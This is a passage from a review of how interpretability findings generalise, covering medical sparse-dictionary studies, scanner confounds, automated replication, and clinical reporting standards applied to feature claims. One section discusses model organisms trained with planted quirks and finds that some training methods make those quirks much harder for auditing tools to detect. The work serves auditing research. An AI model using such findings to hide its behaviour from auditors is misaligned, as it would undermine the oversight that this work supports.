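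| Study | Source of the dictionary | New images | Main result on the new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zafeiriou and colleagues | Prostate biopsies from one centre, then labelled tissue cores | Biopsies from another hospital | AUC of 0.849 for detecting one gland pattern |
| Nerrise and colleagues | 13,218 brain scans from the ADNI study | 1,266 scans from the Australian AIBL study | Latents' links to diagnosis correlate at 0.89 with the original ones |
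| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection | 3,307 X-rays from Indiana University | Editing latents raises a report quality score by 7.7% |

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how its glands are arranged. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained a dictionary with 2,048 latents on the activations of a pathology model, then trained it further on tissue cores in which pathologists had outlined structures such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands. This tied 69 latents to six structures. The detector that scored 0.849 at the other hospital sums the activations of the 24 cribriform latents. A network trained directly on the same labels scored 0.822. The confidence interval for the latents is wide (0.723 to 0.984) because the test covered only 21 patients.

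This is the clearest success so far, but the pathologists' labels had shaped the latents. The further training adjusted the encoder and decoder until the latents predicted the outlines, so the result resembles the external validation of an ordinary classifier. The dictionary also appeared stable for five of the six structures, with AUCs that changed by less than 0.01 across seven runs, three of them starting from independently trained dictionaries. For the sixth structure, which had only five latents, the AUC ranged from 0.719 to 0.860. But training on the labels may have made different dictionaries perform similarly, and the comparison covers summed activations, not individual latents.

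Nerrise and colleagues trained their dictionary without clinical labels. They measured how strongly each latent correlated with an Alzheimer's diagnosis after adjusting for age, and repeated the measurement in Australia. The two sets of correlations agreed closely (0.89). They also report 0.97 for the 16 most often active latents, against 0.74 for a standard dictionary, but these figures compare only how strongly each latent is active in the two studies. A latent can be equally active overall while responding to different patients, so the 0.89 is better evidence. In the original study, the 16 latents predicted which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's, with an AUC of 0.746. Nerrise and colleagues couldn't test this in Australia, where only 11 such patients developed it.

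Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied a model that writes chest X-ray reports. They looked for latents whose removal changed the number of errors, then switched off the harmful ones and amplified the helpful ones. They used the same dictionaries, lists of latents and settings on the Indiana images. The table shows how the edits changed the number of significant errors in about 3,300 reports from each source.

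| Type of error | MIMIC-CXR | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | −654 | −850 |
| False finding | +1,112 | +223 |
| Wrong location | +168 | +76 |
| Wrong severity | +72 | −65 |
| All types, including comparisons with earlier images | +635 | −713 |

The quality score rose by 3.9% on MIMIC-CXR and 7.7% on the Indiana data because it rewards a recovered finding more than it penalises a false one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the features belong to the model, not the original dataset. The tendency towards fuller reports transferred, but the effect on severity errors reversed. The team edited all the selected latents together, so the results can't show whether each one kept its role. Those roles were already uncertain because the team had measured each latent's effect on only 100 X-rays.

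### One biopsy on three scanners

Patients and machines both differ between hospitals, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. Zafeiriou and colleagues separated them by using a public dataset in which each biopsy was scanned on three machines. A grading network used the dictionary's latents to assign each biopsy a grade. The last two columns show the network's agreement with two pathologists, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa.

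| Scanner | Active latents per image patch | Reconstruction error | Share of tumour activation on named latents | Agreement with pathologist 1 | Agreement with pathologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | 46.7 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Grundium | 50.8 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hamamatsu | 48.7 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Grading was clearly worse on the Hamamatsu scans, yet the dictionary reconstructed them slightly better than the other scans and used a normal number of latents. A laboratory that checked only reconstruction and sparsity would have missed the problem. Of the measures in the table that need no pathologist, only the share of activation on named latents indicated a problem.

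Zafeiriou and colleagues suggest that the information is lost in the pathology model, before the dictionary is applied. They report that a network using the model's activations directly also did worse on the Hamamatsu scans, in even more of their comparisons. The explanation is plausible, but the dataset contains grades and no gland outlines, so it can't show whether the cribriform latents still detected cribriform glands on each scanner.

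### When a feature tracks the hospital

The pneumonia network that could distinguish between hospitals had learned a cue that predicted pneumonia only in pooled data. A single latent can mislead researchers in the same way. Suppose a cancer centre supplies 1,000 slides, 800 of them with cancer, and a screening clinic supplies another 1,000, 100 of them with cancer. One latent responds only to the colour of the centre's stain, so it is active on all the centre's slides and none of the clinic's.

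In the pooled data, this latent is active on 800 of the 900 cancer slides (89%) and on 200 of the 1,100 others (18%), which gives an AUC of 0.85. About 16 of its top 20 examples would show cancer, and a researcher would probably label it "tumour". Its AUC within each hospital is only 0.5.

Removing the latent wouldn't expose the mistake, because if the model uses stain colour to predict cancer, its cancer predictions will fall just as they would if a real tumour feature were removed. When Zafeiriou and colleagues removed the latents named for a grade pattern, the network's predictions of that pattern fell by 49% to 98%, far more than when they removed random latents. This shows that the network relies on those latents. The evidence that they represent gland structures comes from the pathologists' outlines and the test at another hospital.

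Medical models encode information about the scanner. Nerrise and colleagues found 11 to 29 latents per layer associated with the scanner's manufacturer, mostly in the last three layers. Their labelling options included only age, sex, a genetic risk factor, diagnosis and other illnesses, so a latent labelled as related to Alzheimer's could also track the scanner.

Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, digitised 8,141 prostate tissue samples under two protocols, A and B. They trained a dictionary with 3,840 latents and a linear classifier that used the latents to tell A from B. Many of the latents with the largest weights responded to the same tissue in both versions, though some also responded to the background. The scanner can therefore affect how strongly an ordinary tissue latent responds, as well as producing artefacts that have their own latents. An activation threshold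 chosen at one hospital could then be wrong at another, even if the latent's label is right.

To measure the scanner's influence on the whole representation, Witte and colleagues looked at each image's 20 nearest neighbours. They calculated the average share with the same outcome, $\bar{y}$, and the average share from the same protocol, $\bar{d}$. With $n_y$ possible outcomes and $n_d$ protocols, their index is

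$$\text{DoRI} = \frac{\bar{y} - 1/n_y}{1/n_y} - \frac{\bar{d} - 1/n_d}{1/n_d}$$

For example, suppose there are two outcomes and two protocols, and 60% of neighbours share the outcome while 80% share the protocol. The index is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the protocol has more influence than the outcome. Removing the latents that best identified protocol B raised the index, while removing random ones changed it little until about 1,000 were gone. The increase is partly a consequence of the method, because removing latents that separate the protocols tends to bring images from different protocols closer together.

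Predicting relapse is a more demanding test. Witte and colleagues trained a predictor on protocol A and tested it on four unseen sets of images. The average AUC was 0.614 with the model's own activations, 0.609 with all the latents, and 0.622 after they removed the 3,500 latents with the highest weights for protocol B. They conclude that removing scanner-specific features makes predictions more robust.

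The gain is small, and the way the latents were ranked suggests another explanation for it. Removing the latents that point most strongly to B leaves the 340 that point most strongly to A, and the four new sets, judging by their names, are variants of A. The predictor may have done better because it kept features suited to A, or because it had fewer inputs. Removing 3,500 random latents for comparison would help to tell these explanations apart. All the images came from one institution's collection, so the experiment tests changes in scanner and tissue preparation, not a change of hospital.

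### A separate model for each group of patients

In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) used repeated discovery instead. They trained the same type of network to outline structures in brain scans, with a separate model and dictionary for each group of people. They counted shared latents by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, but with a similarity threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.7. The model for adults with brain tumours shared 58.9% of its latents with the model for children, 43.2% with the model for patients in sub-Saharan Africa, and 36.1% with the model for healthy people.

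These shares are surprisingly high, because separately trained models usually have different coordinates. Even with a looser threshold, Paulo and Belrose found only 42% agreement between two dictionaries for the same model. The networks may have started from the same pretrained weights, which would keep their coordinates similar, and the dictionaries may have shared a seed. In that case the percentages would measure how far the models moved apart during training, not how far they converged on the same features. Two models trained on the adult scans from different starting weights would provide the missing baseline. The African scans also differed in scanner and image quality, so the lower overlap can't be attributed to the patients alone.

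The latents shared by all the groups mostly represented background, boundaries and stable anatomy, and were not the ones that mattered most for finding tumours. When Ahmed and colleagues changed the strength of these latents in the adult model, the tumour outlines changed little, about as much as when they changed random latents. Changing the latents specific to adults strongly affected the outlines on adult scans and had weaker effects on the other groups.

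### Rerunning another laboratory's research

A laboratory that wants to build on another's finding can start by rerunning the original code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system that does this for interpretability research and tested it on 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate a published result, in ten, an agent had investigated an open question, and the other ten were code repositories written by people. The system completed yes-or-no checklists on whether the results supported the claims, whether the experiments could be reproduced, and whether the findings held for new models, data or related tasks.

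More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check on coherence. These rates don't show how many published findings are wrong, because AI agents had produced two thirds of the projects and many failures involved missing software packages or errors in loading models. The scoring was also strict, because the system ran every evaluation three times and failed a project on a check if any run failed. If each run wrongly failed a sound project one time in five, at least one of three independent runs would fail it about half the time.

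A rerun can recover a mechanism and still fail a check. In a project on how a model predicts acronyms, the rerun found a circuit that overlapped with the original, but the correlation was 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66. The original agent had scored only a subset of the examples.

Three members of the team reviewed the same projects with the same checklists, taking an average of 2.2 hours per project. The system found 67 of the 87 problems they had noticed and 51 they had missed. It agreed with them on more than 80% of the checks, but on only about 45% when it could not run the code. Running experiments adds information that reading a paper does not, although only one person reviewed each project and the reviewers were judging their own system.

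Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, present an AI system that proposes and runs its own interpretability experiments. To test how reliably it runs experiments, they had it reproduce 16 published papers and compared it with Claude Code and AI-Scientist. Human experts and a language model scored the results, and Mechanist scored higher than the other two systems. The test ranks the systems but provides little evidence about the papers' findings. If the published result serves as the correct answer, a system that faithfully reruns a flawed experiment can lose points for getting a different result.

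A language model may also be able to state a famous paper's conclusion before it runs any experiments. Bai and colleagues guarded against this by hiding the original report from the agent that reran the experiments. Mechanist instead uses a separate agent to check whether a supported conclusion still holds when the method, dataset or model changes.

That kind of change matters because rerunning the same code repeats any flaw in the experiment's design. For example, rerunning the original experiment on archetypal dictionaries would not have exposed the effect of their shared starting point. Automated replication can find broken code and misreported numbers with little effort, but someone still has to decide which condition to change.

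### How the test models were made

Laboratories often test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show an odd or harmful behaviour. Because researchers know which behaviour they planted, they can check whether a tool finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether a tool's success depends on how researchers planted the behaviour.

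Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to train 61 variants of two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each variant had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. Six of the methods altered a finished model, using example conversations, invented documents, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, added the quirk to the data for a late stage of the model's original training.

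Quirks that appear more often are easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the variants of each model showed a given quirk about equally often. Success at finding quirks still varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Unrelated data reduced one tool's success in two comparisons, increased it in two and made little difference in four, although earlier work had found that such data reliably hid quirks.

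That tool was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often a language model acting as investigator identified the right quirk using the oracle. The table also includes 96 more models that learned a quirk only by imitating the answers of another model (the teacher).

| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk identified |
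|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Imitation, average of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Imitation of teachers trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitation of teachers trained on invented documents | 21.7% |
| Imitation of teachers trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

The usual ways of making model organisms may therefore make tools look better than they are. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that finished models are easy to read partly because their extra training data have an unnatural style, which an imitator doesn't pick up. Most of the successes also required comparison with the original model, which auditors of a real system often don't have. Dictionaries gave so little usable signal that the team left them out of the main results.

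Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the variation. Putting the training data in three different orders barely changed the scores. But that check covered only the baking quirk, which the tools rarely found, so the scores had little room to vary. The models were also small and the quirks harmless, so results could differ for a larger model that hides a dangerous behaviour.

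*How to train your model organism* (2026) reran two of the tools on the released models, including the logit lens, which converts activations inside a model into scores for the next token. The logit lens's success correlated with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (0.76), and on a test of conversation (0.61). Quirks tended to be easier to read in models that stayed closer to the original in ability. This can be consistent with the finding that more realistic training hides quirks, because the more realistic ways of planting a quirk may not be the ones that best preserve a model's abilities. Both studies found that models with equally frequent quirks can differ greatly in how easily a tool reads them. A tool's success on a laboratory's own model organisms may therefore depend partly on how the laboratory trained them.

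## How would clinical validation norms apply to an interpretability claim?

Researchers applied the three medical dictionaries unchanged to outside images but tested each one differently, so the results are hard to compare. Clinical prediction research has a shared sequence of steps and list of things to report, and most of both can be applied to interpretability claims. This section shows how with an invented example, whose results are also invented. Researchers train a dictionary on the activations of a chat model and say of one latent, "this feature detects requests for medical advice".

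### Turning a label into a testable claim

The label doesn't specify the latent's intended use. Suppose a company wants to use the latent to redirect requests for medical advice to a more cautious version of its assistant. The intended use is to sort messages before the model answers them, and the target population is the messages that people will send to this assistant over the next year, in English and Spanish.

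The researchers also need to define a request without referring to the latent. They might count a message as a request if the writer asks what to do about a particular person's health. "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" counts, and "Who discovered penicillin?" doesn't. Two nurses apply the rule without seeing the activations, because the activations could sway them in doubtful cases.

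The label could also mean that the model uses the latent when it answers, which would have to be tested by intervening on the latent, or that chat models in general have such a feature, which would have to be tested on other models. The company doesn't need either test, because it can sort messages with the latent even if the model doesn't use it.

### Freezing the feature

Before testing, the researchers fix the model version, the layer, the latent's encoder weights, the rule for combining tokens (here, the highest activation in the message) and the threshold. If they switch to another latent or threshold after seeing poor results, they have started a new development study and need new test data.

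An activation of 3.2 is not a probability, so to assess calibration the researchers have to convert activations into probabilities on the development data and freeze that conversion as well. Suppose that, of 10,000 development messages, the latent is off for 8,000, weakly active for 1,000 and strongly active for 1,000. If 2%, 30% and 90% of the messages in these groups are requests, respectively, those percentages become the frozen probabilities. The assistant redirects a message if the latent is active at all.

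On the development data, this rule catches 88% of requests and wrongly redirects 9% of other messages. At these rates, 90% of redirected messages would be real requests if half of all messages were requests, but only 9% would be if one message in 100 were a request. A balanced test set can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it will be in use.

### Two failures with different causes

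The researchers now apply the frozen latent to Spanish messages and to messages from a health forum that is considering the same assistant. They choose both sources before seeing any results. The last row of the table gives the AUC the latent would have if the frozen probabilities were correct for the new messages. This benchmark is used to separate the effect of case mix from that of a changed relation.

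| | Development | Health forum | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with the latent off | 8,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Messages with the latent weakly active | 1,000 | 800 | 60 |
| Messages with the latent strongly active | 1,000 | 100 | 40 |
| Requests predicted | 1,360 | 332 | 72 |
| Requests observed | 1,360 | 332 | 144 |
| Share of requests caught | 88% | 99% | 38% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
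| AUC if the probabilities were correct | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The AUC falls by about the same amount in both places. On the forum, the cause is case mix. Nearly everyone there writes about health, so most messages activate the latent weakly and it can't rank them. The probabilities are still right, and nothing suggests that the latent's meaning has changed. The forum would still gain little from using the latent, since the rule would redirect 900 of 1,000 messages.

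In Spanish, case mix explains only the drop from 0.92 to 0.86. The rest of the drop occurs because 10% of the messages with the latent off are requests, five times the predicted share. Recalibration could correct the probability for this group but couldn't separate the 90 requests in it from the other 810 messages. The estimate that the latent catches 38% of Spanish requests is fairly imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 46%.

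The researchers still can't say that the model handles Spanish differently. They should first check whether the nurses applied the rule the same way in both languages. A probe trained on English activations and applied unchanged to Spanish could then show whether the dictionary has missed something the model represents. Another latent may also have taken over some of the cases, a failure called feature absorption. For example, a latent for medical requests might stay off whenever a more specific one for insulin doses is active. For this reason, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking what share of true cases a latent catches.

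### Testing by intervention

To test whether the model uses the latent, the researchers subtract its contribution and compare the replies. Suppose the share of replies to medical requests that recommend a doctor falls from 80% to 50%, and the share of replies to legal questions that recommend a lawyer falls from 70% to 64%. The effect is 30 percentage points on the target behaviour and 6 on the control. The researchers should also remove other latents that are equally active, and vary the strength of the edit, to check whether any large edit has a similar effect.

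Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, define a score for how specific such an effect is:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(B')|}$$

Here $s(B)$ is the effect on the target behaviour, and the sum covers the target and all the controls. The score in the example is 30/36, or 0.83. With ten controls that each fell by 6 points, it would be 30/90, or 0.33, although the latent would be just as selective. Scores are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same controls.

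An intervention can also give a different result elsewhere because the case mix differs. Suppose removing the latent lowers the share of replies recommending a doctor by 40 points for questions about symptoms and 10 points for questions about medicines. If two thirds of the requests are about symptoms, the average effect is 30 points. If only one third are about symptoms on another service, Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula predicts an effect of 20 points there. An observed effect of 20 points would be consistent with an unchanged mechanism, but an effect of 5 would not. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose using this theory to predict where an edit to a model will work. They present this as an open research question, so nobody yet knows how often the predictions would be right.

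### Counting seeds and models

The company will use a single dictionary, so it doesn't need to know whether another training run would find the same latent. Someone who claims that the model itself has a feature for medical requests does need to know this. Suppose the researchers train ten more dictionaries from different seeds and find a matching latent in eight. The table shows how little a sample this small can establish.

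| Seeds with a match | Estimated recurrence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 16% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

The interval for eight matches out of ten is wide because very different recurrence rates could produce that result. If the true rate were 44%, eight or more dictionaries would match in about 2.5% of experiments, and if it were 97%, eight or fewer would match about as rarely. Even if every dictionary matched, the researchers would need 36 seeds for the lower end of the interval to pass 90%.

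For a claim about chat models in general, the number that matters is the number of models. Suppose the researchers find the corresponding latent in $M$ models and test each on $n$ requests. The average share of requests caught then has the variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Mn}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true share between models, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between requests within a model. If the latents catch about 80% of requests, $\sigma$ is 40 percentage points. If $\tau$ is 10 points, testing one model on 10,000 requests gives a standard error of 10 points, while testing ten models on 100 requests each uses a tenth of the data and gives a standard error of 3.4 points.

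Adding prompts shrinks only the right-hand term. With one model, the researchers can't estimate $\tau$, so they would probably report a standard error of 0.4 points and leave out nearly all the uncertainty. Thousands of prompts from one model are like thousands of patients from one hospital, which give a precise result for that hospital but no information about how much hospitals differ.

### What the researchers should report

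TRIPOD+AI, the reporting checklist by Collins and colleagues, has counterparts for most of these decisions. The table covers its main items.

| TRIPOD+AI item | Counterpart for a feature or circuit |
|---|---|
| Target population, purpose and users (3b) | The models and inputs the claim covers, and what someone will do with it |
| Sources of development and test data (5a) | Where the text came from for training the dictionary, choosing the latent and testing it |
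| Study setting and centres (6a) | Model version, training checkpoint and layer |
| Outcome and blinding (8a, 8c) | The rule for labelling inputs, and whether the raters saw the activations |
| Predictors (9b) | The encoder direction, the tokens it reads and the threshold, or the circuit's list of connections |
| Sample size (10) | The numbers of prompts, seeds and models, each with its own justification |
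| Missing data (11) | Crashed runs, dead latents and settings that produced no circuit |
| Model-building steps (12c) | Every dictionary size, search method and threshold tried, and the reason for the final choice |
| Variation between clusters (12d, 23b) | Separate results for each seed, model and source of prompts |
| Performance measures (12e, 23a) | Discrimination, calibration and intervention effects, with intervals |
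| Updating (12f, 24) | Any new threshold, rotation or search, with results from before and after |
| Differences between datasets (16, 20c) | Differences in language, topic and length, and in how common the concept is |
| Protocol, registration, data and code (18c–18f) | The analysis plan, prompts, dictionary weights and code |
| Handling of poor inputs (27a) | What users should do with inputs unlike those tested |

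Mahale's study of circuit settings shows why the item on missing data matters. More than half of the combinations produced no usable circuit. The share lost was 0.3% under one quality measure and 78% under another, so a single measure supplied more than half of the remaining circuits. Readers can interpret the overall result only because Mahale reported these losses.

TRIPOD+AI requires a report to describe variation between clusters only "if examined". An interpretability version should drop that condition for any claim about models in general. Even then, a complete report could describe a weak study, since a team could honestly fill in every row after testing one seed of one model. Collins and colleagues state that their checklist is not a tool for judging quality.

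The checklist also has broader backing than any interpretability standard so far. Collins and colleagues announced the project in 2019 and began with 65 candidate items. Two hundred people from 27 countries took part in the second of two survey rounds, and a consensus meeting settled the final list. Proposed standards for interpretability mostly come from single research teams.

### Where the clinical analogy is weak

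Clinical researchers can define a population of patients and sample from it, but nobody has done this for language models. Trott notes that developers release models to suit their own research or commercial interests, so the available models don't represent all those that could exist. Trott compares this to cognitive science, which has long drawn too many of its subjects from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries.

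The interval for eight matches in ten assumes independent draws from one population. Dictionary seeds meet that assumption because a random number generator supplies them, but ten downloaded models don't, since some will share training text or descend from the same base model. A claim limited to retrained copies of one architecture avoids the problem but applies to fewer models.

Many interpretability claims also have no observed outcome to check them against. A clinical prediction can be compared with whether the patient died, and a nurse can read a message and decide whether it asks for medical advice. But no record exists of what a model believed, so there is no such check on a claim that a latent represents the model's belief that a user is lying. Researchers can compare the latent with a probe or with the model's own answer, but both are also estimates, and agreement between them isn't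 calibration. For circuits, researchers can always check the circuit's behaviour against the full model's output, but they have no comparable way to confirm that a certain head "detects duplicate names".

Neural networks are in some ways easier to study than patients, because anyone with the weights can copy a deployed model exactly. A claim about that model therefore has to be tested on new inputs but not on other models, and a failure on another company's model wouldn't count against it. For this kind of claim, prompts correspond to patients and the sources of prompts to hospitals. For a claim about models in general, the models correspond to patients.

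Researchers can also run the same prompt with and without an edit, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. The advantage of copying ends when the developer updates the model, and the company would then have to validate its latent again.

### Proposed thresholds

Some recent proposals set standards for how good a result must be. The table includes *External Validity*, a specification from the Mechanistic Validity project, last updated in May 2026. The tests in *External Validity* come from pharmacology, where researchers vary the dose and look for side effects.

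| Proposal | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Average Jaccard index between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap samples | Above 0.8 |
| Mahale | Share of defensible settings that lead to the most common statement | 80%, 90% or 95%, depending on the tolerance |
| *External Validity* | Change in the target component's activation, relative to a neighbouring component | Above 5 |
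| | Effect at five or more intervention strengths | Rises steadily, with a fit ($R^2$) above 0.8 |
| | Effect on the task, relative to another task | Above 3 |
| | Share of the behaviour recovered on new prompts | At least 70% |
| | Loss of effect across at least two prompt variants | At most 30% |
| | Match in another model family | A criterion stated beforehand, such as a Jaccard index of 0.4 |

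Méloux and colleagues call their threshold tentative and ask only for a caveat when a reported circuit is less stable. They also recommend testing other settings and varying the strength of the intervention. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small would fall below the threshold, with a score of 0.67. The subject-verb circuit, which was the same single connection in every bootstrap sample, would pass with a perfect score however little it explained.

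The index also counts every connection equally, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, so changes among minor connections can lower it even when the main ones are stable. Larger samples of prompts should also raise the index, making the threshold easier to reach without any change in the model. Rai and colleagues found that overlap poorly predicted whether a circuit works on other prompts. The index is worth reporting only as a measure of how noisy the search is.

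Mahale's criterion concerns what a company could file with a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, including their "general logic". Mahale proposes that filers list every setting a competent analyst could defend, convert each resulting circuit into a statement by a fixed rule, and calculate

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of combinations of settings that lead to statement $c$, and $N$ is the total number of combinations. A statement is fit for filing if $\pi^*$ is at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of disagreement. In Mahale's experiment $\pi^*$ was 41.1%. It was only 72.9% even for the simplest kind of explanation, which had two possible statements.

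This rule spares the regulator from deciding which settings are correct, but it lets filers draw up their own list of settings. In Mahale's experiment, a filer who could justify a minimum of 5,000 connections would score 100%, but random circuits of that size would too, so the agreement would be little evidence about the model. Mahale requires a citation for every setting, which limits this freedom but doesn't remove it. Even with a high score, all the settings could share the same error.

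The pharmacological tests likewise depend on the authors' choices. The medical latent passes the selectivity test against legal questions, with a ratio of 5. If the control were instead questions about sick pets, and advice to see a vet fell by 20 points, the ratio would be 1.5 and the latent would fail. The closer control is more informative, so authors should name their controls in advance.

The advice to state a matching criterion beforehand is good, but a Jaccard index can't compare heads across models until someone decides which heads correspond. *External Validity* lists the indirect object circuit as not yet matched in another model family, although Tigges and colleagues had already found circuits with mostly the same types of head in Pythia. Whether the finding has replicated therefore depends on a matching criterion that nobody set at the time.

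Barez and colleagues recommend reporting five things: whether importance scores predict the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable the explanation is, whether its parts are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use it. They avoid fixed thresholds, and accept that any threshold may have no theoretical basis and will need adjusting with experience. One of their stability measures is the gap between the best and worst results across settings, divided by the average. Trying more settings can widen that gap but never narrow it, so a threshold on it would reward authors who tried few.

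### Matching the wording to the evidence

Other proposals limit what authors may claim. Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels. "The latent predicts medical requests" is an association. "Removing it makes the model recommend doctors less often" is the result of an intervention. "The model would have recommended a doctor here if it had recognised the request" is a counterfactual, because it concerns what would have happened in one case. Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level.

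Under their checklist, authors state what quantity they measured and the levels of their evidence and their claim, and check that the two levels match. They then list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the settings they varied, and where the claim stops applying. For the medical latent, the last entry might be "this model version, English messages".

In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of 53.5% of claims could suggest more than the method showed. The figure falls to 47% if phrases such as "the circuit" are counted as convention. Language models did most of the classifying, and when seven of them repeated the task, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The study also treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, so an author could follow the checklist and still be counted as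 overclaiming. The study shows that interpretability researchers lack an agreed vocabulary, but the exact rate of overclaiming means little.

Joshi and colleagues also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable. This seems too strong when the edit is fully specified, because researchers can rerun the model on the same message without the latent and read the new reply. A claim about what would have happened "if it had recognised the request" is harder to test, because several edits could count as adding recognition and they might produce different replies.

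Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, also ask authors who make a causal claim to say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports it and list its assumptions in a numbered section. Authors should test at least one assumption, or say what finding would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. A claim based on a dictionary assumes, among other things, that the dictionary recovers the model's own features, that these features have no simpler parts, and that each stands for one concept. The seed experiments and Leask and colleagues' work on dictionary size give reasons to doubt the first two assumptions.

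Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell what the main text contained. A smaller audit provides better evidence, because one person searched the main text of ten papers. None had a dedicated section, though six discussed some assumptions. Lin and Liu recognise that these sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish substantive statements from perfunctory ones.

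Advocates of pragmatic interpretability would judge the medical latent by its success on well-chosen tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work there and fail elsewhere. Clinical prediction suggests that each view suits a different use. A risk model can be useful without describing any cause of disease, provided it performs well on the patients it is meant for. Likewise, the company can rely on direct tests with its own messages. Causal assumptions become important when someone edits the model or expects the latent to work on messages nobody has tested.

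*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None passes all three tests, and dictionaries fail on reproducibility. A single rating for a whole family is too coarse for decisions like the company's, because the same dictionary can contain some latents that recur in nearly every run and others that almost never do.

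Lan and colleagues, writing in June 2026, doubt that anyone can write a lasting rulebook yet. They want a public platform where researchers post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of published work, and gradually turn the lessons into short guidelines. These would be minimum requirements, open to revision, and a study could meet them and still be wrong. Critics object that standards could restrict new methods or come too early. Keeping the guidelines open to revision answers much of that objection, but the platform depends on researchers who currently get little credit for checking other people's work, and Lan and colleagues haven't yet shown that enough of them would take part.

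### If discovery were automatic

The objection that automatic discovery would make general claims unnecessary also applies to this procedure. If software could find the medical latent in each new model within minutes, nobody would need to ask whether the old one transfers. Trott replies that researchers would still need a shared vocabulary, as mentioned earlier, and that a theory of generalisation would still be a measure of scientific progress because it explains what makes two models alike.

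The objection is right that, in practice, the company could rerun the search after every update instead of studying how features carry over between models. But it would still have to validate each new latent, because the results of an automatic search also depend on the sample of text used. A search run on English messages could return a latent that does well on every English test but misses most requests in Spanish.
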